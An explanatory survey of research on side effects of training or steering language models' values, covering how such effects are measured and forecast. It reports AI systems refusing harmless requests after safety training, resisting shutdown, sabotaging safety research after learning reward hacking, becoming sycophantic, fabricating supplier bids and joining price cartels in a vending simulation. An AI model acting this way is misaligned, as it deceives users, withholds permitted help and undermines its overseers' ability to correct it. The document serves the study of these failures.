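# Predicting and detecting the side effects of changing a language model's values

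## What a collateral effect of a value intervention is

A large language model produces text piece by piece, and its billions of numerical parameters determine how probable each next piece is. Developers first set these parameters by training the model on an enormous amount of text, then train it further to answer questions, refuse dangerous requests and otherwise behave as they want. A *value intervention* is a deliberate change to such a model, by training, steering or editing, that is meant to alter one moral or safety behaviour, such as making the model flatter its users less. A *collateral effect*, or side effect, is a change in the model's behaviour that the intervention causes but its makers did not intend. It can be harmful, harmless or welcome.

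The same parameters produce all of a model's behaviour, so training that targets one behaviour can change others. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly in many other situations.

Researchers define side effects differently. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) covers any behavioural change beyond an intervention's primary objective. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses "side effect" only for changes that nobody wanted or expected. The broader definition suits measurement better because people can judge whether they want a change only after someone has seen it. It also includes improvements, which can disappear in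 the next version if nobody notices them.

### How developers change a model's values

Most value interventions are *fine-tuning*, further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model's parameters to make each successive piece of those answers more probable. To teach a single value this way, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues generated 5,000 relevant prompts, sampled answers steered towards the value, and discarded the answers that did not show it (*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, 2026).

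Preference training works from comparisons between answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), its simplest common form, each prompt comes with a chosen answer and a rejected one, and training widens the gap between their probabilities relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that DPO rewards only a wider gap, and that in practice the probability of both answers falls, with the rejected one falling further. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to answers that are not in the training data. This would directly cause side effects, though nobody has established how much it matters.

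In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score often comes from a reward model, a second model trained on human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model.

The training method affects how much other behavior changes. Lambert describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which models learned to navigate city streets using compass directions, then had to use left and right instead. Accuracy per step on the changed task rose from 80.8% to 91.8% after reinforcement learning but fell to 1.3% after supervised fine-tuning. This is probably because reinforcement learning trains on answers the model already tends to write, so it reduces the probability of existing behaviors less.

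Activation steering changes a model's activations without changing its parameters, and its effect lasts only while the steering is applied. *Activations* are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a text. At each layer, they form a long list, or vector, that represents the text so far. According to *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers commonly build a steering vector by averaging the activations for each of two contrasting groups of examples and subtracting one average from the other. When the groups show a character trait and its opposite, the result is a *persona vector*. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) add a persona vector at one layer, at every position in the prompt and the answer, multiplied by a coefficient that sets the strength.

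Researchers often compare two such vectors by their *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), it is about 0.71. If the vectors for honesty and tact have a high cosine similarity, one might guess that training on honesty will raise tact. But Ong and colleagues stress that cosine similarity is the same whichever vector comes first, so it cannot represent a case where steering towards honesty raises tact while steering towards tact lowers honesty.

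Researchers also have to decide whether each answer is tactful. With tens of thousands of answers to mark, they mostly use an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores another model's answers against a written rubric. Ye and colleagues' judge gives each answer 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 according to how clearly it shows the behaviour. Ong and colleagues use a scale from 1 to 4 and had a judge from a different model family re-mark a subset; the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.93. High agreement does not rule out a shared bias. If judges tend to mark short answers as tactless, an intervention that only shortens answers will appear to make the model less tactful. Pope and colleagues therefore treat the judge as a noisy measuring device and test its verdicts statistically on new prompts.

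### Direction and magnitude, forecasting and detection

The collateral effect of a value intervention on an untargeted behaviour is the rate at which the model shows that behaviour after the intervention minus the rate in a comparison model, the *baseline*. The sign of this difference is the effect's *direction*, which is positive if the behaviour is more frequent than in the baseline and negative if it is less frequent. The size of the difference is the effect's *magnitude*.

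Studies scale the size of an effect differently, so their numbers cannot be compared directly. Liu and colleagues divide an increase by the largest increase possible, and a decrease by the largest decrease possible. A model that followed a value in 60% of test cases and now follows it in 80% scores (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5. If it had dropped to 30%, it would score (0.3 − 0.6)/0.6 = −0.5, so a 20-point rise and a 30-point fall count as equal in size. Ong and colleagues fit a line to the judge's scores across steering strengths and report the total change over the range in which the model still writes normal text. They call the change in the steered behaviour the self-effect and the change in any other behaviour a cross-effect.

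The direction of a side effect is worth considering separately because a developer may know that a behaviour is easily disturbed without knowing which way it will change. Different behaviours can also change in different directions. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines models fine-tuned on tasks that were not necessarily harmful. The models became riskier on average in many categories of behaviour, but both model families became safer in their handling of copyright.

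*Forecasting* means predicting a collateral effect before the intervention, from the training data or the internals of the unchanged model. *Detection* means finding the effect in the changed model before release, typically by giving the old and new models the same prompts and comparing their answers. A good forecast lets a developer drop a dataset before paying to train on it. Detection tests the model that people will use, but only on the prompts somebody thought to include.

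### Neighbouring failures

A model has *overshot the target* when it applies a trained behaviour more broadly than its developers intended. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1 on a mixture that included 256 dangerous requests with refusals, and the resulting model declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. It complied with only 39% of the harmless but alarming-sounding requests in one test set. When they cut the stock apology from the training answers and kept the explanation of the danger, compliance on that set rose to 71%, while the model still complied with only 2% of the harmful requests in a standard test. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace such errors to harmless wording in the dangerous training requests, which the model learns to treat as a cue for refusal. Although the balloon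 refusal could be called a side effect on helpfulness, the behaviour that spread is the one the developers were training, and they know roughly where to look for it.

The opposite problem is training that fails to generalize to new cases of the target behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resists temptations very similar to those in the test, such as sabotaging a rival AI. Misconduct on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on better-reasoned answers reduced it to about 3%, but training on near copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) reports a similar failure. Models imitated a safe teacher and a reckless one about equally well on the training tasks, but had much more difficulty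 carrying the safe behaviour over to new tasks. In both studies, training failed to correct the target behaviour in some cases, whereas a collateral effect is a change in some other behaviour.

*Loss of ability* concerns what a model can do. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define a "safety tax" as the drop in a model's average score on reasoning problems from before safety training to after, and set it at zero if the score holds or rises. The name suggests an unavoidable charge; *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues for measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. Ability and behaviour can be hard to tell apart from outside. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, trained a model to write in a plainer, much shorter style and found that its answers about investments contained about 22 percentage points fewer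 of the expected risk warnings. When Han instructed the original and the retrained model to write to the same length, the gap shrank to between three and five points at 400 characters or more, and to nothing measurable at 200 or fewer. The retrained model had apparently not forgotten the warnings; it was saying less of everything. (Han cautions that the logs of these tests do not prove which model produced which answers.)

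*Random variation between training runs* is the easiest of these to mistake for a real effect. Each run depends on a seed, a number that fixes random choices such as the order of the training examples. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) repeated each run five times, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, the trained model fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the seed across three runs moved the results more than any change of data or recipe under study. Three runs are too few to measure this variation well, and the estimated standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points had a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

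Ye and colleagues partly address this problem by counting a side effect only if the trained model shows the behaviour more often than the upper end of the 95% interval for the untrained model. This accounts for random variation in the untrained model's sampled answers, but not for variation between training runs, and it detects only increases. If a dataset made a model less willing to keep secrets, the test would miss the change unless somebody had listed "reveals secrets" as a behaviour to look for.

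### The choice of baseline

The obvious baseline is the original model. Comparing with it shows a developer what users will notice when the new version replaces the old one, but it doesn't separate the effects of what the model was taught from the other effects of fine-tuning. To separate them, researchers train a control model on harmless data of the same kind. Han kept the prompts, the training recipe and the amount of data fixed and changed only the text of the answers. On one untargeted test, the two groups of models moved in opposite directions from the original. Fraser and colleagues instead trained a control model on its own answers, so that it went through fine-tuning but saw little new content. In steering experiments, a random vector can serve as the control.

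### An invented example: curing white lies

Suppose a chat model praises bad poems to spare the poets' feelings. Its developers fine-tune it on 2,000 conversations in which the assistant gives a kind but truthful opinion. They also train a control model on 2,000 ordinary conversations of similar length, unrelated to honesty. They repeat each kind of training with three seeds and test every model on 500 prompts per behaviour. The numbers below are invented. They show the percentage of answers that display the behaviour, with the range across seeds in brackets; the last two columns give differences in percentage points.

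| Behaviour | Original | Control | Fixed model | Fixed minus original | Fixed minus control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells a white lie (target) | 40 | 39 (37–41) | 6 (4–8) | −34 | −33 |
| Keeps a confidence | 90 | 89 (87–91) | 72 (69–75) | −18 | −17 |
| Is tactful | 80 | 79 (76–82) | 77 (71–83) | −3 | −2 |
| Refuses a harmful request | 96 | 90 (88–92) | 90 (89–91) | −6 | 0 |
| Admits uncertainty | 50 | 51 (49–53) | 66 (63–69) | +16 | +15 |

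The fix works on its target, but it also makes the model much worse at keeping confidences. The decline is about the same against either baseline, with no overlap between the seeds. This is an unwelcome collateral effect. Perhaps the model has learned that a truthful answer must be complete, so it repeats what someone asked it to keep private, even though declining to tell would not be lying.

After honesty training, the model refuses harmful requests six percentage points less often than the original model, but no less often than a control trained on ordinary conversations. Users will get a less careful model, so the drop is a collateral effect of the intervention as a whole. The honesty content of the training data did not cause it, since ordinary conversations lowered refusals just as much. Rewriting that content would not help, and the developers would do better to mix some refusals into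 whatever they train on.

The three-point fall in tact is smaller than the spread between seeds, so we can't tell from these data how the training affects tact in general. But a company releases only one model. If it picks the run that scored 71, its users get a model nine points less tactful than the old one. The choice of 500 prompts can't explain a difference that large, so the change in that model is real, even though chance in training produced it.

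Admitting uncertainty rises by fifteen or sixteen points. Nobody trained for that, so it is collateral too. Most developers would welcome it, but the table doesn't show whether it is an improvement. The model has become better at recognising its limits if the new admissions come on questions it used to get wrong, but it has only learned to hedge if they come on questions it still answers correctly.

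## Recorded cases of training that moved other values

Developers and academic researchers have measured real side effects much like the invented ones in the white-lie table. In some cases, well-meant training made models less honest or less accurate. In others, training in one field improved conduct in other fields, or a small, narrow dataset changed a model's behaviour almost everywhere.

### Well-meant training that did harm elsewhere

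Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents, meaning other AI agents that try to cheat or mislead it. Anthropic writes in its test report for the next version, the Opus 4.8 *System Card* (2026), that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". It therefore left the training out of Opus 4.8.

The repair also had side effects. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench 2, in which a model manages a vending-machine business for a year. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, haggles with them by email, and sets prices. Its score is its final bank balance. At the maximum effort setting, Opus 4.7 ended with $10,937 and Opus 4.8 with $2,992. At a lower setting, they ended with $7,971 and $5,787 respectively. Anthropic attributes the lower balances to Opus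 4.8 falling for scams more easily and striking worse deals, roughly the weaknesses that the dropped training was meant to fix.

Honesty did improve. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports none of the deception or power-seeking that its testers had seen from other recent Claude models. Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors did.

It is unclear how much of this the dropped training explains. Anthropic's short account of the finding gives no effect size, and successive releases differ in far more than one set of training tasks. Andon Labs had also seen deception from Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, so Opus 4.7's business training may not have been the only source.

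The results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, don't settle whether removing the robustness training weakened Opus 4.8's resistance. When the models operated a computer's graphical interface with reasoning switched on and no added safeguards, single attacks succeeded 7.14% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.46% against Opus 4.7. It would be easy to blame the missing training for that gap, but in web browsing, attacks succeeded less often against Opus 4.8 (31.5% of attempts, against 40.0% for Opus 4.7). The browsing comparison is itself biased towards Opus 4.8, because the testers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7.

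In August 2026, TechRepublic reported in *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* that the later model Opus 5 had set a record balance of $11,182 while fabricating supplier bids. High profits and dishonesty had both returned. Perhaps it is difficult to teach a model to bargain hard without also teaching it to lie, but the cause could be anywhere in Opus 5's training.

Experiments outside the companies isolate causes much better. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, took 1,617 real conversations and had every answer rewritten in a warmer tone with the same content. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, and tested the original and warm versions on questions with checkable answers. The warm models' error rates rose by 8.6 percentage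 points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the average rise was 7.4 points.

They also tested for sycophancy, a readiness to agree with users even when they are wrong, which was the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw an update of GPT-4o in April 2025. When the researchers added a mistaken belief to the question ("I think the answer is London"), the warm models made 11 points more errors than the originals. Around 7 of those points are the general loss of accuracy, so roughly 4 reflect extra agreement. Sadness mattered as well: the gap was 11.9 points when the user sounded sad and 5.2 when the user expressed admiration or deference. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the averages for plain questions.)

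As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations but with cold, terse answers. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The warm models gave shorter answers, but warmth training still raised errors by 7 points after adjusting for length. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, also raised errors, but the increase was smaller and less consistent. Warmth itself is therefore the likely cause. The usual release tests would have missed the rise in errors, because the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before and, apart from one drop in the smallest model, kept their scores in general knowledge and mathematics.

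Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, object that answers rewritten by a language model may carry that model's own values into the training. The cold control partly answers this objection, since its answers were rewritten too. They instead used four existing collections of paired answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better by people or models. For each of fifteen values, they kept the pairs in which only one answer showed the value, then used DPO to train eight models to prefer that answer. Training on one value tended to make the models show related values too, and sometimes contrasting ones. Training on positive values also made the models safer. But all fifteen values made the models use more human-like language, and so made them more validating and sycophantic.

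The result is surprising because the fifteen values include deception and violence. If training on honesty and training on deception both make a model more flattering, the cause probably isn't the content of either value. A control model trained on randomly chosen pairs would help to settle this. Arora and colleagues also reversed the preference wherever raters had rejected the honest answer, which happened in 55% of the honesty pairs. Training on honesty therefore meant training on many answers that raters had judged worse, which could have affected the result. The labels also vary in accuracy, since human annotators saw violence in 99% of the answers chosen to show it but empathy in only 38% of those chosen to show empathy.

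Intuition is a poor guide to which values carry this risk. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet to rate 3,602 value labels by how likely overemphasizing each one in training was to make a model more sycophantic. Claude placed 2,072 of them on the risky side, including helpfulness, thoroughness and efficiency, and placed intellectual honesty on the safe side. These ratings are a language model's guesses. The one for intellectual honesty seems to conflict with what Arora and colleagues measured, though "honesty" in a set of preference pairs may mean something different from "intellectual honesty" in a list.

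### Benefits that spread

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) describes an attempt at OpenAI to produce good side effects on purpose. The researchers generated realistic conversations that call for fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in twelve fields including medicine, law and engineering. In an ordinary run of reinforcement learning, they replaced 5% of the data with these conversations and rewarded answers that met a rubric for the relevant trait. The comparison model received the same amount of training on ordinary data alone.

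The trained model's score on the traits rose from 0.41 to 0.61. It also beat the comparison model on 44 of 53 other tests, by 9.1 percentage points on average. The team had not used these tests in training, and they covered matters such as deception, cheating on code and mental health. Thirty showed a statistically significant improvement and three a significant decline.

In a narrower version of the experiment, the researchers used only conversations about health, and the model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. One of these tests contains programming problems that can't be solved honestly, so a model that passes must have cheated. The model's score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. However, its 3.7-point improvement on a general test of misalignment could easily have been chance.

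Jagadeesh and colleagues also reused the full set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead of the traits. Scores did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests they compared, whereas rewarding the traits had improved scores on seven, so the benefit came from what the training rewarded.

The same training made the model refuse more. On the alignment tests, where refusing is sometimes right, refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9%. In everyday chats they rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Refusing doesn't explain most of the gains, since the trained model also scored higher on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers compared only questions that both models had answered. The gains could also come from the model learning to recognise tests and behave well in them. On sixteen tests built from real user traffic, which are harder to recognise, the average gain was much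 smaller, at 3.6 points. The error bars leave out variation between training runs, so some of the smaller differences may not appear if the training is repeated.

OpenAI had less success with midtraining, a stage between a model's first training on general text and its later training on tasks. Tice and colleagues (2026) had found that adding documents about badly behaved AI systems during these early stages makes a model behave worse, and that adding documents about well-behaved ones may make it behave better. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports experiments on three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. Researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents in which AIs choose well and another on as many in which AIs choose badly, and the third skipped this stage. All three then had the same training in mathematics,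 coding and reasoning, without safety training, which could have obscured differences between them.

The three models were trained with documents about well-behaved AI, documents about badly behaved AI, or neither. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, they ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. On most tests of open-ended chat, the two models trained with the documents scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model trained with neither. The documents about well-behaved AI helped in a test that gives the model an incentive to blackmail someone, but the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. In tests where the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

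The researchers guess that both sets of documents made AI misbehaviour a more prominent subject for the model, which then learned good conduct more readily in later training. A developer who ran only the multiple-choice test would have wrongly concluded that the good documents improve the finished model's behaviour in conversation, and one who only read the documents would have wrongly expected the bad ones to harm it.

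The two OpenAI projects differ in too many ways to show which kind of training has wider effects. One rewarded the model's own answers late in training, while the other added third-person stories early on. They also used different models.

### Narrow data with broad effects

The most dramatic cases come from training data that researchers deliberately made bad or odd. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security holes. The resulting models sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice or acted deceptively when asked about things unrelated to code. When the researchers changed the requests to ask for insecure code for a computer security class, the code was just as insecure but the answers were now honest, and the broad misbehaviour did not appear.

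OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes the effect as a result of training on wrong answers in almost any narrow area, not just code, and traces it to an internal representation of a misaligned character. Jagadeesh and colleagues produced it with bad medical advice. They trained a model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning on such advice, and its scores fell by 0.36 on a general misalignment test and by 0.27 on compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models. After training on the same data, the model with the beneficial traits fell by 0.08 and 0.16. They caution that a long course of any reinforcement learning might have given the same protection, since the first model had gone through none.

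Fine-tuning on narrow data can change a model's behaviour beyond the trained task even when the data is morally unobjectionable. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. In unrelated conversations, the model then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for instance by naming the electric telegraph as a major recent invention. The bird names all dated from the same era, and the model's behaviour shifted to match it.

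Reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, can spread in a similar way. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training in which the tricks worked. As Jagadeesh and colleagues recount, the model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research. Ordinary safety training on chat prompts made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that exploiting the scoring was acceptable reduced the spread, as in the computer-security class example, where the prompt also allowed the behaviour.

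Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, weakened refusals in three small models without training them on any harmful examples. They created harmless requests that a safety-trained model tends to refuse, and trained the models to answer them normally. Afterwards the models complied more with harmful requests on three safety tests. Fine-tuning on ordinary harmless data weakened refusals comparatively little.

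According to Wang and colleagues, harmful compliance spreads beyond the training examples only when the training demands a large change in the model's behavior and the model can't fit the examples with a narrow rule that leaves its refusals elsewhere unchanged. When the size of the change was held equal, harmful compliance increased about ten times as much without such a rule as with one. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters. The experiment that separated the two conditions used one training run per setting, so the finding of a large difference is more reliable than the exact ratio.

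### What the cases share

Several of these experiments kept the subject of the training data but changed what the model learned to do with it. Ibrahim and colleagues paired the same conversations with warm or cold answers; Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations with two different rewards; Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the reason for requesting it. Each time, the side effect shrank, vanished or reversed. The topics in a dataset are therefore a poor basis for predicting side effects. A forecast requires knowing which answers the training favours and what those answers would suggest about whoever gave them.

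But training on opposite lessons sometimes had the same effect. The midtrained models stayed at or above the baseline in chat after training on stories of either good or bad AI, and Arora and colleagues' models became more flattering after training on either honesty or deception. In these cases, even a careful forecaster reasoning from the moral content of the data would get the direction wrong for one of each pair.

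Models also do not move along a single scale from good to bad. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the scores of a series of OpenAI models on many alignment tests and found an average rank correlation of 0.11, where 1 would mean that every test ranks the models the same way and 0 that the rankings are unrelated. The correlation is higher than chance would produce, which they take as a sign of shared underlying traits, but it is weak enough that knowing how one behaviour will change helps little in predicting most others. A useful forecast therefore has to specify which behaviour it covers. For example, the warm models became less accurate while their refusals held steady, and the models trained on positive values became safer but more sycophantic.

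The experiments with deliberately bad data are relevant to well-meant fixes because they show that a few thousand narrow examples can change a model's behavior far outside their subject, and because they use the same training methods that developers use for repairs. In some cases the data are also close to what a real repair would use. A developer whose model refuses too many innocent questions would naturally collect such questions and train the model to answer them, which is very nearly what Wang and colleagues did. Flawed scoring like that in the experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues can occur in any large training run, although the documents about cheating helped their model learn to exploit it.

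But these experiments provide little evidence about how often an ordinary fix goes wrong, or in which direction. Wang and colleagues searched for data that would weaken refusals, and insecure code became famous because its effect was so extreme. Bad data also conflict with nearly everything a model learned in earlier training, whereas training in tact or honesty mostly agrees with it. If Wang and colleagues are right that the size of the required change matters, most fixes should affect other values less than training on insecure code does. The exceptions would be fixes for stubborn faults, where the model's behaviour is furthest from what the developers want.

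Effects of ordinary size are also harder to detect. A few conversations are enough to identify a model that says humans should be enslaved. But suppose errors rise from 15% to 22%, which is about the average effect of training for warmth. That rise is nearly three times the standard error when each model answers 500 questions, but only about one and a half times when each answers 125. A developer using the smaller test could reasonably attribute the rise to chance and release the model.

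The published cases can't show how often fixes have side effects either, because researchers seldom publish papers about fixes that changed nothing else. A fair estimate would require testing a large set of ordinary fixes, chosen before anyone knew their effects, on the same list of behaviours.

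## Forecasting side effects by reading the training data

Reading the training data and working out what it will do to the model takes fewer resources than any other way of forecasting a side effect. The insecure code and outdated bird names examples suggest that working out the effect can be difficult.

### What researchers expected before emergent misalignment

Before Betley and colleagues published their insecure-code results, they surveyed researchers who had not heard about the findings. Respondents rated how surprising they would find each item on a long list of possible experimental results, which included the real ones. Owain Evans, who worked on the paper, wrote in a thread reproduced in *On Emergent Misalignment* that respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Evans later told the 80,000 Hours podcast that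 he knew of no theoretical argument that had predicted the effect.

The survey measured surprise, so we can't tell from it how far off the respondents' forecasts would have been. Someone who calls a result very surprising might have given it a 1% chance or a 15% chance. The task was also easier than real forecasting, because the right answers were already on the list. A developer reading a new dataset has to think of the possible side effects first.

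Betley's team had not anticipated this side effect either. They had trained the insecure-code models for an earlier project on whether models can describe behaviour they have learned. When those models rated themselves as poorly aligned with human values, the team checked and found that the models were in fact poorly aligned.

After the result was published, many people online said it was obvious. *On Emergent Misalignment* doubts most of them but accepts that one commentator, Colin Fraser, had predicted that interfering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others unpredictably. His prediction was correct, but it didn't specify which behaviour would change or in which direction.

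### A test with thousands of datasets

Ye and colleagues built a collection of 6,575 datasets, large enough to test forecasts properly. Each dataset has about 150 prompts and answers, and training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on it makes one of eight behaviours more common: recommending self-harm to unhappy users, treating drunk driving as normal, threatening the user, resisting being shut down, talking as if it lived in the nineteenth century, becoming distressed when criticised, favouring academic careers, or siding with a superior alien civilization against humanity.

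An automated search generated candidate datasets and favoured those that changed the model's behaviour while looking ordinary. Stronger language models then judged the results again, and 6,575 of 9,119 candidates passed. One of these datasets consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, and LLM judges rated it as natural as real training data, but the model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies.

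Three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 tried to pick each dataset's behaviour from the list of eight, and all three missed it for 20% of the datasets. Claude Opus 4.8 had no list but could name four possible side effects per dataset. For 19% of the datasets, none of the four matched.

Ye and colleagues then gave 64 of the datasets to 25 machine-learning researchers, most of them at PhD level. Each researcher read nine datasets and chose one of the eight behaviours for each one. They saw ten examples from each dataset at first and could open all 150. One of the nine datasets was an attention check that showed its behaviour openly, and Ye and colleagues excluded four people who got it wrong. The other 21 made 168 predictions.

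Scoring these predictions is complicated because many datasets induce several behaviours. The main scoring accepts any behaviour the dataset induces, so a random guess is right half the time. The stricter scoring accepts only the behaviour the search was aiming for. The last row of the table is calculated from the study's figures.

| Forecaster | Any induced behaviour | Intended behaviour only |
|---|---|---|
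| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, at a high reasoning setting | 86% | 57% |
| Always answering "resists shutdown" | about 67% | 12.5% |

"Resists shutdown" does well under the main scoring because 67% of the study's datasets induce it. Someone who chose it every time, without reading anything, would have scored higher than the researchers. Ye and colleagues believe that training on their datasets makes the small model more willing to engage with questions about its own shutdown, where it used to give stock disclaimers. When GPT-5.6 Sol missed the intended behaviour, it usually chose "resists shutdown", which accounts for most of the difference between 57% and 86%.

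The stricter scoring is therefore a better measure of what a forecaster learns from the data, though it is too harsh in marking a correct forecast of a real side effect as wrong if the search was for a different one.

Even the 57% depends on how the team chose the 64 datasets. The team took equal numbers of datasets that none, one, two or all three versions of GPT-5.6 had already identified, so the three versions had to average 50% on this set under the stricter scoring. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would be right about an ordinary dataset. The comparison with people is more informative, since they read the same data and did much worse.

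People and models tended to find the same datasets difficult. Under the main scoring, the researchers scored 24 points above chance on datasets that all three versions had identified, but 5 points above chance on those that all three had missed. The researchers spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset and opened more than the first ten examples in 35% of trials. A developer planning an expensive training run would presumably read for longer, but the study doesn't show how much that would help.

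### Whether the effect belongs to the data

Reading a dataset can only predict its effects if they are roughly the same whichever model learns from it, or if the reader knows how the models differ. Ye and colleagues trained five other models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on every dataset. Two were from the Llama family and three larger ones were from the Qwen family. For 72% of the datasets, the intended behaviour increased in all five models. The proportion ranged from 55% for drunk driving to 85% for the nineteenth-century character. Effects that were harder to foresee were also less consistent across models. The proportion was 84% for datasets whose effects all three versions of GPT-5.6 had identified, but 53% for those where none had.

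Ye and colleagues conclude that the side effects are largely properties of the data. That conclusion may be too strong, because they compared each trained model only with its untrained version. They later found that ordinary training data can push some behaviours over their threshold, so part of the apparent transfer may come from fine-tuning in general. For a follow-up release with 18 behaviours, they trained 40 control models on random samples of ordinary data. They now count a dataset's effect only if it exceeds the controls' average by more than three standard deviations.

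The insecure-code experiments suggest that side effects also depend on the model being trained. Evans told 80,000 Hours that this dataset caused much less misalignment in weaker models than in GPT-4o. A weaker model may not understand why slipping a security hole into a beginner's program is harmful, so it may not learn anything general from doing it. If so, a forecaster has to know how the model will interpret the data as well as what the data contains.

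Some effects don't even recur in the same model. When Ye and colleagues retrained Qwen3-1.7B on 540 datasets from the follow-up release, 66% passed the new test again and 75% passed the older, easier one. The original and repeated scores correlated at 0.96. The failures were mostly datasets with weak effects, and many had probably just slipped below the threshold. Still, someone who predicted that the first result would repeat would have been wrong a third of the time under the new test.

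Of the datasets whose intended effect recurred, 96% also induced at least one of the other 17 behaviours, and the average was four. Forecasting a probability for each behaviour would therefore be more useful than naming a single side effect.

### Building a better forecaster

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) contains about 5,000 questions, each naming a model, a dataset and a type of misconduct, such as deception or sycophancy. The forecaster gives the probability that training the model on the dataset will increase the misconduct by a statistically significant amount, and by more than training on harmless data usually does. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of misconduct.

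To find the answers to the forecasting questions, the team trained the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each type of misconduct, 20 times each. Each question has one bad option, and the team measured how often a model picked it. The final test has 426 forecasting questions about the five strongest models and about datasets not used to build the forecaster. The misconduct increased in about 22% of them.

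The main score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a forecaster gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen case where the misconduct increased than to one where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Seventeen leading language models that were simply asked for forecasts scored between 0.48 and 0.65. On a version of the test with equal numbers of yes and no answers, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%.

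GPT-5.6 Sol did much better in the study by Ye and colleagues, probably because its task there was easier. It was given eight behaviours and the information that each dataset induced at least one of them, so it only had to choose which. A reader may be able to tell that a dataset encourages sycophancy without knowing whether the effect is strong enough to change a particular model.

Chen and colleagues got better forecasts by dividing the problem into four numbers:

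- how coherently the dataset pushes towards the misconduct in question;
- the highest such score for any type of misconduct, which measures how strongly the dataset pushes towards bad behaviour in general;
- how often this misconduct increased in earlier training runs on weaker models;
- how often the target model already picks the bad option before training.

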